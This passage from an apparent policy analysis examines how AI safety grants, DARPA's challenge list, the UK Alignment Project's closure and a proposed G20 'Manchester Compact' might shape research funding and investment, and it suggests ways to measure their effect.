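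Company programs can also reflect commercial interests more than government priorities. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The company had recently released two such models, and it pays the grants in credits for its own service. The research may still be valuable, but the company had plenty of reason to fund it without official encouragement.

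Staff lists and project titles from 2024 would distinguish new work from relabeled work better than counting grants with "safety" in the title.

If a statement succeeds, the risk is instead that everyone crowds into the named topics. Interpretability already gets far more attention than its grants would predict, and an official list gives young researchers another reason to choose it. The Action Plan's three headings omitted O'Brien's example of interactions among many agents, though DARPA included a challenge on defending groups of agents a year later. Any mistake in an official list would spread to the whole field, as in Morris and Shin's model. DARPA chose its challenges for national security, so they lean toward problems such as keeping an agent from leaking information between classification levels, which matters less to the public.

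DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. That keeps it current, but a doctorate takes about five years, and a student who chose a subject because it was on the June 2026 list might see it dropped before graduating. Students could come to discount the list, as investors in Chinese industries have learned to discount support that tends to lapse.

Government support can change quickly, as it did in Britain. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first 60 grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, the institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A research group that had spent the spring preparing a proposal lost some time, and a start-up that had hired staff would have lost more. Both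 will trust the next announcement less.

The American side is also fragile. IAPS noted in July 2025 that the future of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the three bodies behind AI Forge, had been uncertain until six weeks earlier. The Action Plan mentions the center 17 times, but Congress had not established it in law. The next administration could close it and abandon the priority with one decision.

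### The Manchester Compact

Britain has now proposed something closer to a pure signal. Burnham also said in the November 30 statement that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The idea is untested because the compact has no agreed text and investors have had no time to respond.

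The compact's call for independent checks is the part most likely to attract private money. If several large economies expected AI developers to submit to outside testing, evaluation companies would have customers, and investors could back them without waiting for a research grant. The effect would depend on whether governments intended to enforce the checks. American developers would have less reason to hire testers if the United States stayed out, as it did with the Paris declaration. The compact would do much less for research on future systems because that research doesn't produce a service to sell.

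To prepare a fair test, researchers could start now, before any agreement exists, by recording venture deals and staff numbers at companies that evaluate AI models and at similar security companies whose products the compact would not cover. They could then follow both groups through 2027. Britain would be the wrong place for this test because its latest Budget also pays for frontier AI testing. A better test would use evaluation companies in G20 countries that sign the compact but spend nothing on it.
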